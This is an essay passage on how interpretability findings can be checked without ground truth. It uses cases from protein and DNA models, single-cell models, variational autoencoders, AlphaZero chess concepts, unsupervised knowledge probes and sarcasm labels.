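In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer of a small version of the protein model ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept with an F1 score above 0.5, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons per layer matched a concept this well. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched these concepts, though hundreds still matched single amino acids.

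The matching rule could give a high score to an entry that was active in only a small part of a region. One entry was active at two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never active outside these regions, but it covered only 1.1% of the labeled amino acids, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou counted a region as found if the entry was active anywhere in it, which raised the score to 1. This rule is reasonable for testing whether an entry detects a region, but a high score shows only that the entry marks something inside the region, which may not be the biologists' category.

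Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the entries could be labeled with Swiss-Prot concepts. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 random entries, then use the descriptions to predict how strongly each entry would respond to other proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. But Claude also received the database's information about those proteins, and the test left out entries with few strong examples. Both choices favor entries related to what biologists had already recorded.

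Some apparent errors were gaps in Swiss-Prot's labels. One feature was active on a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labeled as having a sequence pattern called a Nudix box. Another database confirmed that the protein has one, so biologists already knew about it. Simon and Zou also proposed unlabeled binding sites in some bacterial enzymes, but those sites still need testing.

The number of matches also depends on the model. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matched 233 of 476 concepts in a version of ESM-2 with three billion parameters, but only 72 to 95 in the version with eight million. Someone who studied only the small model couldn't tell whether the other concepts were absent or just hard to find. In *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins, the researchers could label 13.7% of the dictionary entries, compared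 with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. They treat these figures as minimums, because an entry counts as wrong whenever it is active where Swiss-Prot has no label.

*ProtSAE* (2025) trains its autoencoder with known labels so that the dictionary entries match biological concepts. This may make the dictionary more useful, but the matches are no longer independent evidence that the protein model uses biologists' categories.

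In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to describe entries that databases miss. They calculated 44 numbers for each amino acid, mostly about the shape of the surrounding chain, such as how sharply it bends and twists. They then trained a small model to predict from these numbers where each entry would be active. In the fourth of the protein language model's six layers, the predictions beat shuffled data for 93% of entries, compared with 61% for database labels applied to individual amino acids.

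But beating shuffled data is a weak test. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.01 and perfect prediction scores 1, 82% of the entries that passed scored below 0.3 and only 6% above 0.6. The shapes also came mainly from AlphaFold, another neural network trained on protein data, so some of the agreement may reflect what the two models have in common. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this risk and checked a small sample against structures measured in experiments.

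Shape could also separate entries that shared a database label. For example, four entries with the same label responded to different parts of the labeled region. Of these protein studies, this one does the most to describe structure that databases had not labeled. But the researchers described that structure using bends, twists and distances, which they had chosen beforehand, so they replaced one list of variables with another.

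### An evolutionary tree in a genome model

Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a DNA model of the same name that learned to predict the next letter in genomes from all domains of life. In 2025 the company Goodfire reported that the model's activations reflect the evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Its researchers averaged the activations over samples of each genome to get one point per species, linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbors, and measured distances along the links. These distances correlated with evolutionary distance at 0.78. The researchers also trained a linear map into ten dimensions to reproduce the evolutionary distances, and reported a correlation of 0.98 on held-out branches.

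*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this in four and a half days with 2,458 species. The correlations were 0.38 along the links and 0.50 with the linear map. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Goodfire's, because Goodfire had not said which species it used or exactly how it trained the map, and the second sample may have covered the tree less evenly. But the replication tested its map on its training species, which normally raises the correlation, and the result was still much lower than Goodfire's.

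Even a high correlation wouldn't show that Evo 2 represents ancestry, because related species have similar DNA in many crude ways. Suppose the letters G and C made up 50% of an ancestor's DNA, and this share drifted to 40% in one branch and 60% in another. Each branch then split in two, leaving four species at 38%, 42%, 58% and 62%. Species from the same branch differ by 4 points and species from different branches by at least 16, so this percentage is enough to reconstruct the tree. A network that tracked this percentage would place related species close together. Goodfire tried to separate ancestry from sequence similarity, but critics replied that its controls didn't remove genome-wide statistics like this one.

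Letter counts explain at least one other apparent achievement of Evo 2. The two strands of DNA carry the same information in complementary letters, read in opposite directions. Evo 2 seems to treat the two versions of a real sequence alike, and *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) examines whether it does so because it has learned how the strands are related. The researchers scrambled sequences while preserving how often each short string of letters occurred, and concluded that these counts fully explained the behavior.

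*What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared five DNA models with counts of all 4,096 possible six-letter strings on 57 classification tasks. The counts did better than the activations of a one-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 52 tasks, and adding those activations to the counts made predictions worse on 48. Another model, NTv3, improved on the counts in 46 tasks, so the test can detect a model that adds something useful.

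Even so, a linear function of the counts predicted only about 17% of the variation in a typical dimension of Evo 2's activations. The rest could come from the order of the letters, more complicated functions of the counts, or noise. Civale and colleagues didn't test evolutionary trees, and they used a smaller version of Evo 2 than the replication did, but their counts would be an obvious baseline for the tree.

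Good sequence prediction doesn't guarantee a usable tree either. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models were good at predicting hidden amino acids but consistently failed to recover evolutionary relationships on its benchmark. Biologists had already used genome sequences to infer the tree that Evo 2 may contain, and Goodfire's researchers used that tree to train their map.

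### Cells and simple addition

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. Biologists hope these models will reveal which genes control which others. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites research in which the models' attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not the causal pathways between them.

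Behavioral tests are also discouraging. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used data from an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained several models on all the single changes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62 pairs. No model did better than a very simple rule that adds the two single effects. If boosting gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and boosting gene B lowers it by 0.5, the rule predicts that boosting both will raise it by 1.5.

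Without that comparison, a researcher might spend months looking for a causal network the model never learned. But a model that fails this test may still contain other structure. A search through all 96 attention heads of one such model, scGPT, found an arrangement in about 8 to 10 dimensions that put blood cells in order of development, from stem cells to mature types. Extracted as a separate program, it ordered cells better than the standard tools it was compared with. However, the developmental branches were ones biologists had already drawn, and this result was selected after many combinations of biological targets and methods had been tried.

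### Tables and synthetic shapes

*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) compares a known-structure task with messier data. The researchers trained 75 variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few numbers (here ten) and reconstruct it from them, on five datasets. Four were tables about incomes, credit, bank marketing and wine. The fifth was dSprites, a set of synthetic pictures in which shape, size, rotation and position vary independently.

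To measure tidiness, they sorted the features of each dataset into groups, such as demographics and education. They then worked out what share p of each number's response came from each group. If G is the number of groups, the score is

M = 1 − average of (−Σ p log p) / log G.

The score is 1 if every number responds to a single group and 0 if every number responds equally to all of them. The average was 0.125 for the pictures and 0.092 for the tables, which is 26% lower (the abstract reports about 50%). With three groups, a number scores 0.125 if 59% of its response comes from one group and the rest is split evenly between the other two, and about 0.09 if the main group's share is 55%. Neither kind of network was tidy, and the difference between them was small. When Roy and colleagues assigned features to groups at random, the average across all the networks fell only from 0.099 to 0.080.

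Advice based on the pictures didn't carry over to the tables. The β-VAE design adds pressure to keep the ten numbers independent. It did almost as well as a standard network on the pictures, but on the income table, changing any of its ten numbers barely affected the output. It also reconstructed that table badly. Across all 75 networks, those with weaker effects tended to reconstruct their data worse (effect strength and reconstruction error had a correlation of −0.89). Roy and colleagues tried only one strength of the added pressure, so less pressure might have avoided these problems.

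Another of their methods measured how much of an effect passes through each layer. It gave nearly 100% for every layer on both kinds of data, because these networks had only one path from input to output. The networks' design, rather than messier data, caused this failure.

Roy and colleagues attribute the lower scores on tables to correlated features, since age, education and occupation are correlated in real life, while shape and position in dSprites are not. This gives some support to the idea that tasks with known structure favor tidy representations, though the evidence includes only one set of images. They also defined the groups for the tables by hand, so they could not have detected structure that cut across those groups with their score.

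### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that grandmasters didn't have. They started from positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then compared activations along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with activations along worse lines, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

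v · h(preferred) ≥ v · h(worse)

at each step, while keeping ‖v‖₁ small so that most of v's entries would be zero. Nobody had to name the concept first.

The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions involving the same concept. This test removed most of the candidates. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games.

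Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study had no comparison group that practiced without AlphaZero's solutions, so practice alone could explain some of the improvement.

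Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero is still the best example of interpretability finding something that people had not already labeled. But they looked only for single directions with few nonzero entries, then discarded any they couldn't teach to another network. If some of AlphaZero's strength lies in thousands of small exceptions, their method would have missed it.

Chess also has a built-in score, because better moves win more games. Researchers who want to find out what a language model knows beyond what people can check usually have no such score. One proposal, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It trains a probe to give a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation the probability p⁻, while minimizing

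(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

A probe that gives 1 to true statements and 0 to false ones has zero loss. But so does a probe that only detects whether the original statement mentions a banana, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does and the reverse if it doesn't. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can meet the consistency requirement. In its experiments, such probes often picked up some other prominent feature instead of knowledge, so dropping the labels didn't remove the bias toward features that are easy to find.

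### Sarcasm and moral judgment

Labels for sarcasm depend on who provides them. In 2020 Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy distinguished sarcasm that a writer intends from sarcasm that readers perceive. They asked Twitter users to label their own tweets, which gave 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. Existing sarcasm detectors did much worse on these than on earlier datasets, and Oprea and Magdy suggested that the earlier datasets might have been biased or covered mostly obvious cases.

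A probe's high accuracy can hide disagreement about what counts as sarcasm. Suppose intended and perceived sarcasm coincide in 900 of 1,000 remarks. A probe that detects intended sarcasm perfectly is also 90% accurate for perceived sarcasm, so researchers using either definition would think it worked. If they follow the common practice of dropping examples that people label differently, the probe is 100% accurate for both. This makes the representation look tidy, but it removes the only examples that could show whether the representation tracks intended or perceived sarcasm.

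Moral judgment presents a similar problem. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's sentence representations roughly ordered actions by how acceptable people found them. This tidy result in a contested domain concerns judgments averaged over people, and averages can hide disagreement. Two people who rate an action 1 and 9 out of 10 have the same average as two who both rate it 5. A direction that separates helping from killing also doesn't show how the model represents questions that people argue about.

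Bai and colleagues, whose open-ended questions included sarcasm, used an automated checker to test findings on new models and examples. Its judgments agreed with human experts' more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. Checks like these catch careless work and findings that don't generalize. But two careful teams could pass all of them while using different definitions of sarcasm.

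### What can stand in for ground truth

The most widely available substitute for ground truth is testing whether an explanation predicts a network's behavior on new inputs. An explanation that passes can't just be fitted to old examples, but two explanations can make the same predictions. Most photographs that show a cat's ears and whiskers also show its eyes, so a researcher would need unusual photographs to tell which of these features a classifier relies on. A program can apply 10,000 rules as easily as one, so this test doesn't have to favor tidy explanations. It does favor them if a person has to make the predictions, or if researchers stop at the first simple rule that does better than chance.

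Interventions can show whether a network uses information or only contains it, especially if researchers state the expected result beforehand. Simon and Zou tested three entries that respond to the amino acid glycine when it occurs at every third position. When they increased the entries' activity at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another three positions later. Entries that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position where the researchers intervened. The test is convincing, but Simon and Zou chose it because the result was easy to measure, and they note that effects are harder to demonstrate for more complex biological patterns. Interventions with stated outcomes therefore work best for tidy findings, because a researcher who can't say what an entry represents also can't say what should happen when it changes.

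When independent methods agree, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. If two methods each report false structure 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will do so in only 1% of cases. If their errors have the same cause, both could do so in up to 10% of cases. Probes, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis all work most easily with strong linear features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between methods with unrelated errors. Requiring agreement also favors tidy findings, because a messy structure that only one method can detect will look like a mistake.

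If people perform better after studying a network's concept, the concept probably isn't noise, and it applies to more than the examples in which researchers found it. But the grandmasters may have learned a rule of their own that leads to the same moves. This substitute favors tidy findings more than any of the others, because a concept that people can't learn fails the test even if the network relies on it heavily.

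Biologists mostly want to know whether a finding is true of the world, and laboratory experiments can confirm that it is. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies amino acids that may help small antibodies withstand heat. Some were already known to do so, and others are new candidates. Biologists could test the new ones by making antibodies without them and measuring the temperature at which those antibodies fall apart.

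That experiment would test the biology but wouldn't show how the network works. Posner and colleagues point out that interpretability explains the model, and the model may not have learned how the world works. An amino acid could stabilize an antibody even if the network had based its prediction on something else. The network could also rely on something false it had learned about another amino acid, and a correct account of the network would then fail in the laboratory. Because experiments are expensive, biologists are also more likely to test a claim about one amino acid than one about 200 weak interactions.
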